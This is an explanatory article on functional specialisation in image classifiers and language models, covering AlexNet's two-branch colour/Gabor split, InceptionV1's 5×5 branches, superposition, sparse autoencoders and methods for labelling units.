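# Functional specialisation in AlexNet and other image classifiers, and in the parts of language models

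## What specialisation means and how these networks are built

Functional specialisation means that one part of a brain or artificial neural network serves one function more than others. Neuroscientists have long used the idea. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a review of methods that neuroscience and machine learning could share, gives the example of the fusiform face area, a patch of human cortex that responds more to faces than to objects. Machine-learning researchers have looked for similar divisions in image classifiers and, later, in language models.

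The designers of these networks choose the wiring and the training procedure, but they do not assign jobs to the parts. Any division of labour arises during training. Whether the parts specialise, and how cleanly, affects how far people can understand a large network by studying its parts one at a time, because a part that does roughly one thing is easier to understand by itself than one that does a little of everything.

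### Units, filters and training

A neural network is a chain of layers, each with many units. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. In most image classifiers, it then replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). The unit's output is called its activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input.

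Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers. Each filter in such a layer is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum of the patch it covers at every position. A filter with positive weights along a diagonal and negative weights on either side gives high numbers wherever the image has a bright line at the same angle. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel. Since these activations all come from the same weights, researchers usually treat the channel as a single unit.

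AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), sorts photographs into 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. The filters in the first layer measure 11 by 11 pixels, with a separate weight for red, green and blue at each pixel, and move across the image four pixels at a time. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, and the last gives a probability for each class. The network has about 60 million weights, too many for the memory of one graphics card in 2012, so its designers split it across two. In that year's ImageNet competition, their entry, which averaged the predictions of seven such networks, left the correct class out of its five best guesses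 for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Krizhevsky and colleagues found the weights by gradient descent, the standard method for networks of this kind. Training starts from small random weights. The network classifies a batch of images, 128 at a time in this case, and a formula called the loss turns the result into one number, which is lower when the correct classes get higher probabilities. Calculus then gives the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight *w*, AlexNet's version of the step was:

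*v* ← 0.9*v* − 0.0005*εw* − *εg*

*w* ← *w* + *v*

Here *g* is the gradient for that weight, averaged over the batch, and *ε* is the learning rate, which began at 0.01. The term 0.9*v* carries over most of the previous step, and the 0.0005 term pulls each weight slightly towards zero. Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times and took five to six days. The rule has no term for colour, shape or any other subject matter, and it treats all units in a layer alike.

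### Transformer language models

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The language models discussed here are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in a way that suits the search for specialised parts. Each token starts as a long list of numbers, its embedding, which becomes a running vector called the residual stream. Every part of the model takes its input from this vector and adds its output back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

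Each layer adds to the vector in two stages. In the attention stage, several attention heads work independently and in parallel, moving information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the current token's vector. For example, a head might bring information from a name to a later pronoun. The feed-forward stage then works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many units, usually called neurons, as the running vector has entries.

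Because each layer's contribution is a sum over its heads or neurons, researchers can subtract one head or neuron and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. The individual entries of the running vector are less useful to study. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the vector, along with all the weights that read from or write to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to mean something. Feed-forward neurons cannot be rotated in this way, because a non-linear function acts on each of them individually. This is one reason why people looking for single meaningful units in a transformer tend to study these neurons.

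In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all of the feed-forward layers contain many parallel networks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it, whereas a dense model uses all its feed-forward weights for every token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes mixture-of-experts as the dominant choice for scaling language models, mainly because it saves computation. The name "expert" does not imply that a network specialises in anything.

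### Response, need and location

Reports of specialisation often fail to distinguish three claims. The first, about response, is that a unit's activation is much higher for one kind of input than for others. The size of that difference is the unit's selectivity. The second, about need, is that without the unit the network fails at one function but still performs the others. The third, about location, is that units with related functions sit in the same built-in part of the network, which may be an expert or a branch. A branch computes for one or more layers without access to the parts beside it.

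Suppose a small network sorts photographs of fruit and has two branches, with units A1 and A2 on the left and B1 and B2 on the right. A1 and B1 both respond to red, and the output layer can use either, so the network sorts strawberries just as well without A1. A1 is highly selective but not necessary. B2 has almost no selectivity, with an activation of 5.1 for lemons, 4.9 for limes and 5.0 for everything else. But the output layer multiplies that small difference by a large weight, and nothing else in the network separates lemons from limes. If B2 is held at 5.0, the network confuses those two fruits but makes no other new mistakes. The two red units are in different branches, so neither branch specialises in red. If B1 and A2 swapped places, the left branch would specialise in red, but the network could still do without either red unit as long as it kept the other.

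Holding B2 at 5.0 is an ablation. To ablate a unit or group of units, researchers remove its contribution, usually by fixing its output at zero or at its average over many inputs, and then measure what the network can no longer do. The choice of value can matter a lot. Zero is far below even B2's activation for limes, so fixing B2 there would bias the output layer towards "lime" for every picture. A careless reader might conclude from this that the whole network depends on B2.

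Neuroscientists also have to distinguish the areas that respond during a task from the areas the task needs. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, finding that an area becomes active during a task establishes only a correlation, and showing that the area is necessary takes damage or some other intervention. Even a lesion that harms a hard task and spares an easy one can mislead, because the hard task may be the first to fail whichever part is damaged. A double dissociation, in which removing part A harms function X but not Y and removing part B harms Y but not X, is better evidence.

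Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured separately what groups of units in image classifiers respond to and how much performance depends on them. They used an algorithm to sort the units into clusters, based on either the weights between units or the correlations between their activations, and compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A cluster was "important" if removing it lowered performance more than removing a random group did, and "coherent" if its units tended to respond to the same features of the input. Clusters were important more often than chance would predict, but on average they were not always more important than random groups. They were reliably more coherent than random groups, except when the feature was the class label.

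Separating two parts of a network does not force them to do different work. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit, and the task required recognising digits and exchanging about one bit of information, namely whether the two digits were both odd or both even. This setup favours specialisation, yet the modules specialised only weakly with a ninth of the possible connections between them in place, a level that counts as very modular by the usual measure. Specialisation rose sharply only when the modules were almost cut off from each other. These are toy networks, and Béna and Goodman limit their conclusions to that setting, but the result is enough to show that we cannot infer what a part does from the wiring alone.

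### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units cannot be described by a single label. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier somewhat later than AlexNet, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argue that no subtle shared property explains this, because images generated to excite the unit show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. A unit like this is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents.

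Olah and colleagues offer an explanation in the same essay. At one layer of InceptionV1, they found a unit that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows on top. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. It does this by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular pattern of activation across units, and letting these directions overlap slightly. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

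*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for representing three features with two units. The activations of the two units, which may be negative in this example, are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The features have directions 120 degrees apart: cat is (1, 0), car is (−0.5, 0.87) and tree is (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are present, their directions add. We read a feature back by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

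| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Totals for cat, car, tree | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a picture contains one feature, the reading is exact. When it contains two, the reading shows both at half strength. When it contains all three, their directions cancel and the units give the same output as for an empty picture. Both units are polysemantic, since unit 1 reacts to all three features and unit 2 reacts to cars and trees.

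Gradient descent produces arrangements like this one without anyone designing them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, a network with a two-dimensional narrow layer kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, because rare features seldom interfere with one another. It is less clear how far this applies to large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge.

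A polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition, however. Shi and colleagues take two features that each have their own unit and rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees. Both units now respond to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles, so they don't overlap, and rotating back recovers the original arrangement. Someone who labelled each unit separately would miss that the layer still separates the two features cleanly.

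A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. Researchers record a layer's activations on many inputs and train a second network to reproduce them through a much wider layer, in which only a few values can be active at once. Each value in the wide layer has a direction, and together the directions form a learned dictionary of features. In the toy case, an ideal sparse autoencoder would return one entry each for cat, car and tree. Real ones are less reliable. They can split one feature into several entries, and Shi and colleagues cite a finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the entries as candidates until an intervention confirms that they affect the model's behaviour.

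### Kinds of evidence

Inspecting the learned weights can show which pattern a unit detects and which earlier units feed into it. In a convolutional network's first layer, one can view the filters as small pictures. Researchers label a unit by running many inputs through the network and naming what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. This gives evidence that the unit responds selectively, but not that the network depends on it.

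Ablating a unit tests only whether the network, as trained, needs it. As Leavitt and Morcos point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the other weights were learned with the unit in place, so the damage from removing it does not show whether the network had to develop such a unit.

Routing records, which exist only for mixture-of-experts models, show which tokens each expert receives but not what it does with them. Herbst and colleagues note that an expert may receive a token and still add almost nothing to the running vector. Training experiments change the wiring, the data or the loss and retrain the network from scratch, so they can show what causes specialisation and whether a network can work without it. Leavitt and Morcos used this method in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) to test whether image classifiers need units that are selective for single classes.

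## How features divided between AlexNet's two branches

Branch specialisation means that features of one type gather in one branch instead of spreading randomly across all branches. The earliest known case is in AlexNet, which had two branches, each on its own graphics card.

### The wiring and the 2012 observation

Each card held half the filters in every convolutional layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues limited traffic between the cards by letting them exchange activations only before the third convolutional layer and in the fully connected layers.

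| Convolutional layer | Filters on each card | Input to each filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | The image |
| 2 | 128 | The 48 first-layer channels on the same card |
| 3 | 192 | All 256 second-layer channels, from both cards |
| 4 | 192 | The 192 third-layer channels on the same card |
| 5 | 128 | The 192 fourth-layer channels on the same card |

The first two layers on each card therefore form a branch, and a second pair of branches runs from the third layer's output to the fifth layer. All 96 first-layer filters receive the same image. Apart from the random starting weights, a first-layer filter on one card differs from one on the other only in which second-layer filters receive its output. During training, its gradient comes only through those second-layer filters, so any consistent difference between the two sets of 48 must arise through them.

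Krizhevsky and colleagues printed the trained first-layer filters as 96 small colour pictures. The filters on one card were largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other were largely colour-specific. The researchers attributed this split to the restricted connections and reported that it happened in every run, whatever the starting weights, although the colour filters could end up on either card.

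The 2012 paper covers the subject only in these few sentences about one figure. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not give the number of runs, score the filters for colour or print the filters from a second run. The figure is hard to dispute because it shows the weights directly. The claim that the split appears in every run had weaker support until other people retrained the network.

The same paper reports that AlexNet had a lower error than a network trained on one card, by 1.7 percentage points for the single best guess and 1.2 points for the best five guesses. This difference combines the effect of the split with the effect of extra filters, because the one-card network had only half as many filters in its first four convolutional layers. Its remaining layers were full size, which gave the two networks about the same number of weights. Separating the two effects would require training an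 unsplit network with AlexNet's full number of filters in every layer.

Some later versions of AlexNet leave out the split. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) omits it because graphics cards now have plenty of memory. A study of "AlexNet" may therefore be about a network without branches.

### Retraining and other networks

In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) reported that the same division appears consistently when AlexNet is retrained. It also appeared when they split the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet. In their more exact description of the two groups, one branch has black-and-white Gabor filters, which detect light and dark stripes at a particular angle, and the other has low-frequency colour filters, which respond to broad patches of colour.

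They also found the division in the second layer, where a filter's weights are no longer visible as colours. To examine that layer, they used feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly excites a given unit. Their essay relies on pictures and gives neither the number of retrained networks nor a measure of how clean each split was. But the division recurred across datasets and architectures, so it is very unlikely that the 2012 figure showed an accident of one training run or a peculiarity of ImageNet.

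The division between branches is much less clear in AlexNet's later layers. Voss and colleagues saw what looked like dozens of small clusters of units, each belonging to one branch or the other, rather than one overall split, and they could not rule out that these were patterns in noise. In their experience, specialisation in later layers is obvious mainly when a branch is a small fraction of its layer, because it then has room for only a few kinds of feature, but each of AlexNet's branches holds half of a layer. The first layer may be an exception because it contains so few kinds of feature.

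Voss and colleagues also count residual networks as branched. In these image classifiers, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, so blocks can work partly in parallel, as attention heads and experts do in language models. They report that in very deep residual networks, such as one with 152 layers, blocks typically specialise, but they give no measurements.

### The 5×5 branches of InceptionV1

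Their best numerical evidence comes from InceptionV1, which has nine blocks, each with four branches whose outputs join at the end of the block. The branches differ in number of units and filter size. The 5×5 branch has the largest filters and, in the blocks they examined, few units.

In block 3a, the 5×5 branch has 32 of the 256 units. Voss and colleagues found nine units in the block that distinguish black-and-white from coloured areas, all in this branch. In the next block, 3b, the 5×5 branch has 96 of the 480 units, including all 30 related to curves, such as detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes. The 5×5 branch of block 4a seemed to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but Voss and colleagues had not sorted all the units in that block and so could not count them.

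How likely is the first result by chance? Suppose the nine colour-contrast units had fallen at random among the 256 places. The first has a 32 in 256 chance of landing in the 5×5 branch. If it does, 31 of the remaining 255 places are in that branch, and so on down to the ninth unit:

32/256 × 31/255 × 30/254 × … × 24/248 ≈ 0.0000000025

This is about 2.5 in a billion. The same calculation for the 30 curve units gives about 1.7 in 10²³. Voss and colleagues give looser upper bounds of one in 10⁸ and one in 10²⁰.

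Voss and colleagues noticed the pattern before calculating these numbers, rather than choosing the categories and the branch in advance, so the numbers can't be taken at face value. Counting the other matches they might have reported partly corrects for this. If they would have reported a match between any of 100 categories and any of the network's 36 branches, they had 3,600 chances to find something as unlikely as the colour result. The probability of at least one such find is at most 3,600 × 2.5 in a billion, or about 9 in a million, so random placement is still not a plausible explanation.

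Bias in how a category is defined is harder to correct for. Someone who already knows which units are in the 5×5 branch may unintentionally define a category to fit them. This is somewhat less of a concern for the curve detectors, because researchers had studied them as a family before the essay appeared. But the count of 30 also includes spirals, double curves and other shapes, so it depends on a broader category than the plain curve detectors.

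Even a perfect calculation would rule out only random placement. Filter size alone could produce the same pattern. A 5×5 filter covers 25 positions, so it can follow a curve across an area, which a 1×1 filter cannot do. Curve detectors might therefore gather in the 5×5 branch because they work best there.

Voss and colleagues raise this problem and reply that blocks 3a and 3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If filter size alone decided where features go, they would expect some curve detectors in the 5×5 branch of 3a and some colour detectors in the 5×5 branch of 3b, but they see neither. This counts against filter size as the whole explanation, but only to the extent that the two blocks have similar features. AlexNet's first layer is better evidence because its two branches have equal numbers of filters of the same size.

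The counts also treat each unit as having one label, but many units in InceptionV1 are polysemantic. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked instead for features that may involve several units. Gorton first trained sparse autoencoders on single branches, assuming that each feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. A sparse autoencoder trained on all of block 3b showed that this assumption was often wrong. The share of a feature that lay on the 5×5 branch ranged from almost nothing to about 80%, and many features seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were common among the features most concentrated on the 5×5 branch, which agrees with the earlier count. But none lay entirely on that branch, so the count of 30 units out of 30 overstates how cleanly the features separate.

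In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied a similar method to blocks 4a to 4e. Each autoencoder had a dictionary 16 times as wide as its block and allowed 32 entries to be active at once. In four of the five blocks, the 5×5 branch was associated with animals. In 4b the features mostly concerned an animal's pose or position, such as facing left, while those in 4d and 4e were more often specific to a species. Colour features in 4d tended to lie on the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov presents these as examples and did not sort every feature.

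The percentages in this study are hard to interpret. Bozoukov counts one animal feature in block 4c as specialised because about 40% of its "norm" lies on the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the block's 512 units. That is well above the 13% or so that an evenly spread feature would score if the norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. But if the norm is the ordinary length of the vector, an evenly spread feature would score the square root of one eighth, or about 35%, and 40% is only slightly higher. Bozoukov gives no such baseline. Gorton's highest figure is safer to read as specialisation, because the corresponding baselines for block 3b are 20% and 45%.

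Bozoukov also traced connections between blocks by removing an activation and finding which feature in the next block changed most. In one example, features for animals facing left and right in 4b fed an animal-face feature in 4c, which fed features for dogs' fur and legs in 4d, and the 5×5 branch contributed most to all of them. Bozoukov takes this as a sign that specialisation carries over from block to block. However, the four branches join after every block, so the next 5×5 branch can receive input from all of them. If similar features still recur in branches with the same filter size, filter size probably has some influence.

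### How training could produce the split

Voss and colleagues suggest, as an intuition they did not test, that branches specialise because a feedback loop during training amplifies small initial differences between them. Suppose the first-layer filters on AlexNet's card 2 happen to start out slightly more sensitive to colour than those on card 1. The second-layer filters on card 2 can use this to lower the loss, so gradient descent strengthens their connections to the colour-sensitive filters. Stronger connections send back a larger gradient, which makes the first-layer filters even more sensitive to colour. A lone colour filter on card 1 gets less of this reinforcement because the second-layer filters there mostly combine stripes.

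Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, examined the role of gradient descent in a simpler design. Their networks have *M* branches with identical architecture, and the network's output *f* is the sum of the branches' outputs:

*f* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*<sub>M</sub>

Only the random starting weights differ. For a single output, the gradient for a weight *w* in branch *k* is a product of two factors:

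∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*v*<sub>k</sub>/∂*w* × ∂*L*/∂*f*

The second factor is the same for every branch because it depends on the error of the whole network. It becomes zero once the sum is right, whichever branch supplied it. The first factor depends only on the branch that contains the weight.

Suppose a network has two branches with one unit each, and for an input of 1 it outputs 0.8 when the correct output is 1. With the usual squared loss, the factor shared by both branches' gradients is −0.2. If the first unit is active, with a slope of 1, and the second is almost inactive, with a slope of 0.01, the gradients are −0.2 and −0.002. The first branch therefore makes nearly all of the correction, and once the error is gone, the second learns nothing more from this example.

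In toy problems of this kind, Brokman and Gilboa found that usually only one or a few branches were active for each input. Adding branches made training succeed more often, but the number that were ever active stayed almost constant, and the rest gave outputs near zero for every input. They then trained a classifier with 16 small branches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some branches contributed mainly to particular classes, and others gave almost no output. Branches also specialised within a class. One gave its most confident outputs for close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another for whole bodies. In a network that generates faces, different branches produced highlights, softer lighting, colour and texture.

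Since the branches were identical, filter size cannot explain these divisions. The mathematics is less conclusive, because the split into two factors, though exact, holds for any network that adds up its branches, including one where every branch does the same thing. To explain specialisation, Brokman and Gilboa conjecture that for most weights and inputs the branch's own factor falls to about zero, in which case small changes in one branch would no longer affect the gradients in the others. In support of this, they found that in the trained classifier the gradients of first-layer weights depended mostly on other weights in the same branch.

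*What Matters in Branch Specialization?* (2021) adds tests that silence one branch at a time. Its two-branch networks received artificial pictures of striped patches. In the first experiment, one branch was convolutional and the other fully connected, and the networks had to estimate the stripes' angle and the average colour. In all ten runs, the convolutional branch specialised in the angle and the fully connected branch in the colour. The average squared error on the angle was 0.0074 both for the whole network and for the convolutional branch alone. It was 0.3367 with only the fully connected branch, the same as with both branches silenced.

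The researchers then trained a network with two identical convolutional branches to predict angle and size. The division was usually clear but no longer complete. One branch alone had an average error of 0.050 on the angle, compared with 0.272 for the other and 0.008 for the whole network. Different architectures therefore made it predictable which branch would do which task, but a division could occur without them. It also depended on the training schedule. The identical branches specialised when the tasks alternated on every pass through the data, but both contributed to both tasks when training spent ten passes on one task before each switch. These networks were very small and had only two separate tasks, so the results are better evidence that a division can arise this way than of how it arises in a photograph classifier.

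Theorists have studied the feedback in networks without non-linear functions, which they can analyse exactly. Consider two parallel paths of three layers that carry the same feature, with one weight per layer. If every weight in a path is *a*, the path multiplies the feature by *a*³, and each weight's gradient is proportional to *a*². Weights of 0.11 and 0.10 differ by 10%, but their squares differ by 21%, so the stronger path grows proportionally faster and the gap widens. When the two paths together carry the feature at the right strength, the error is zero and both stop changing, which leaves the weaker path with very little of the feature. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, showed that parallel paths generally develop this way, assuming infinitely small training steps. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep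 Linear Networks* (2023) reports that temporarily handicapping one path early in training lets the other learn more of the feature, and that this effect is stronger in deeper networks.

Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that realistic step sizes can reverse this result. Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves around a solution. If it is greater than 2 divided by the step size, gradient descent overshoots and cannot settle. Kim and Lee proved that sharing a feature equally among *H* paths of *L* layers, where *L* is more than 2, multiplies the sharpness by *H*<sup>2/L − 1</sup>. For two paths of 20 layers, this is about 0.54. With large steps, the feature first concentrates in one path, as in the earlier theory. That solution then becomes too sharp, and the resulting oscillations move part of the feature back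 to the other path. They saw the same behaviour in a small non-linear network.

We do not know which side of that threshold AlexNet's training fell on. Both theories also model each feature as growing separately, so they can explain why one feature settles in one path but not why all the colour features settle in the same one. The loop that Voss and colleagues describe could explain this, because later units combine colour features with one another.

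AlexNet's two branches have no connections between them until the third layer. A partial separation might not have been enough for them to specialise, since Béna and Goodman's connected modules specialised only weakly.

### The same division in networks without branches

AlexNet's two branches determined only where its Gabor filters and colour filters formed, since both kinds also form in the first layers of networks without branches. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) reports filters tuned to stripes at particular angles in every layer of AlexNet and in the other architectures it covers. *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (2019) describes a method that produced separate colour and orientation filters from images alone, without class labels, and compares them with the separate groups of colour and orientation cells in the visual cortex.

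Voss and colleagues suspected that the connections between filters are also divided, even in a network without branches. Colour filters might connect mainly to one set of second-layer units and black-and-white filters to another, with weak connections between the two groups. Branches would then follow an existing division. To check, they took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, so that an inhibiting connection counted as much as an equally strong exciting one.

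In this invented example, each number is the strength of the connection between a first-layer unit (row) and a second-layer unit (column).

| | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R | Unit S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour filter 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour filter 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripe filter 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Stripe filter 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The average strength is 3. If we subtract it, every 5 becomes 2 and every 1 becomes −2. Now give each row and column a score: +1 for the colour filters and for P and Q, and −1 for the stripe filters and for R and S. Each entry in the table is then 2 × its row's score × its column's score, so one set of scores describes all sixteen connections. Singular value decomposition finds such scores for any table of numbers, without knowing what the units detect. It writes the table as a sum of patterns, each made from row scores and column scores, and puts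 the pattern that accounts for the most variation first. (Without the subtraction, the first pattern in this example would give every unit the same score and the colour division would come second. Voss and colleagues do not mention subtracting an average, although they also refer to the method as principal component analysis, which normally includes that step.)

In InceptionV1, the first pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, whether the network had learned from ImageNet or from Places. The second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This led to the prediction that a first layer with four branches would divide by fineness as well as by colour. Voss and colleagues trained such a network and found one branch with fine black-and-white filters, one with medium and mostly black-and-white filters, one with medium colour filters and one with coarse colour filters. A successful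 prediction is better evidence than another pattern found by looking, though they show only one network of this kind. The decomposition cannot show on its own that the units form separate groups, because it would find a main direction of variation in their connections even if they ranged smoothly from colour to black-and-white.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested more directly for groups of units with weak connections between them. They treated each network as a graph in which the absolute value of a weight was the strength of the connection between two units. They then used an algorithm to divide the units into clusters, usually 12, and measured how well the division worked with a score called the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of connection weight that crosses from one cluster to another. Because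 some weights are always larger than others, a network can look clustered by chance, so they compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within every layer.

Six networks trained on ImageNet were all more clustered than would be expected from their shuffled copies. Results for smaller convolutional networks were mixed and depended on the training method. The differences could be modest. Some fully connected networks were trained to read digits with random units switched off, and then 90% of their weights were removed. When these networks were divided into four clusters, about 46% of their connection weight crossed between clusters, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes such networks as "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

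That version also includes a control with meaningless images and random labels. Ten networks that memorised 3,000 of these images were all more clustered than every one of their 320 shuffled copies. Twenty other networks were trained on 60,000 images and learned nothing, and none of them was more clustered than all of its shuffled copies. So the clusters seem to come from learning and not merely from many steps of gradient descent.

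Clusters in the weights may not have a recognisable function. Hod and colleagues found that, on average, removing such clusters did more damage than removing random groups in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, but slightly less in a residual network. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing a network's weights into clusters lowered its accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

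Filan and colleagues' results only loosely support the idea that AlexNet's branches followed an existing division. AlexNet has two branches, but when they looked for two clusters instead of 12, none of the fully connected networks they tested was significantly more clustered than its shuffled copies. They also clustered whole networks, whereas the colour division concerns the first two layers. A closer test would apply their method to the weights between those two layers in an unbranched network and check whether the best two-way cut separates colour features from black-and-white ones.

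## Labelling the units of image classifiers

Beyond AlexNet's first layer, a unit's weights apply to the outputs of other units instead of to pixels, so the weights are much harder to interpret. Researchers therefore usually label a later unit by looking at images that activate it strongly.

### Collecting images that activate a unit

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used this method on a network modelled on AlexNet but without its branches. They ran photographs from outside the training set through the network and kept the nine strongest activations for each unit they examined.

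A photograph contains much besides whatever activated the unit, so Zeiler and Fergus also traced each activation back to the pixels. They set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's steps in reverse. When the network runs forwards, it shrinks its grids of activations by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Zeiler and Fergus recorded where each of these values came from. In the reverse pass, they put values back in those places, replaced negative values with zero and applied each layer's filters flipped horizontally and vertically. The result is an image of the patterns that contributed to the activation.

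Units in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and units in the third to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer units were more specific to certain classes, with some responding to dogs' faces and others to birds' legs. Fifth-layer units responded to whole objects in varied poses, including dogs and keyboards. The tracing showed that one fifth-layer unit was responding to grass in the background of its nine photographs, which had seemed to have little in common.

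To check the tracing, they slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded how the activation changed. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region identified by the tracing. The same test showed that a unit can respond strongly without mattering much to the classification. In a photograph of a car, the most active fifth-layer unit responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

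In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) made this kind of inspection quantitative. They trained a network with AlexNet's architecture to sort 2.4 million photographs from Places into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training labels named the scene but not the objects in it.

For each unit, Zhou and colleagues showed paid online workers the 60 images that activated it most, cut down to the region responsible. They found this region by covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at each of about 5,000 positions in an image and measuring how the activation changed. The workers named the theme of the 60 images, marked those that did not fit, and put the theme into one of six categories, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. A unit's precision is the share of its images that fit the theme. If 50 of the 60 show lamps,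 for example, the precision is 83%. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above the cut-off of 75%.

In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units seemed to detect objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people, and six each detected a different type of lamp. A network with the same architecture but trained on ImageNet, which has many animal classes, had 15 units that detected dogs.

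Across object classes, the number of units for an object in the scene network correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most useful one for recognising a scene category (0.84) than with how often it appeared in a separate set of labelled scenes (0.54). Together with the difference between the two networks, this suggests that the training task strongly influences which units develop.

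A precision score covers only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Zhou and colleagues ran roughly 200,000 images through their networks, but each unit's score is based on only 60 of them. A precision of 83% for lamps does not measure how many other lamps left the unit inactive.

### Synthesising an image

Three years before AlexNet, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) proposed activation maximisation, which searches among all possible images instead of only those in a collection. The aim is to find the image *x* that makes a unit's activation, *a*(*x*), as large as possible while keeping the overall size of the pixel values within a fixed limit.

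The search starts from random pixels. It follows the gradient, as training does, but the weights stay fixed and every pixel moves a small distance in the direction that raises the activation:

*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*

Here *η* is the step size. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. For a first-layer unit, the image that activates it most is a scaled copy of its filter, so the pictures of AlexNet's first-layer filters are a special case of this method.

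Erhan and colleagues worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of photographs. For each unit, they started the search from nine random images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

In larger networks, the search often produces an image people can't recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives an example from CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. An image made to maximise the output for "bell pepper" produces a very high output but looks like noise. Researchers therefore add a penalty *R*(*x*) for unnatural images and maximise *a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*). The penalty may discourage sharp changes between neighbouring pixels or extreme pixel values. Another solution is to train a second network, the generator, to produce realistic images and to search only among those. This makes the pictures much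 clearer, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of what we recognise comes from the unit and how much from the generator.

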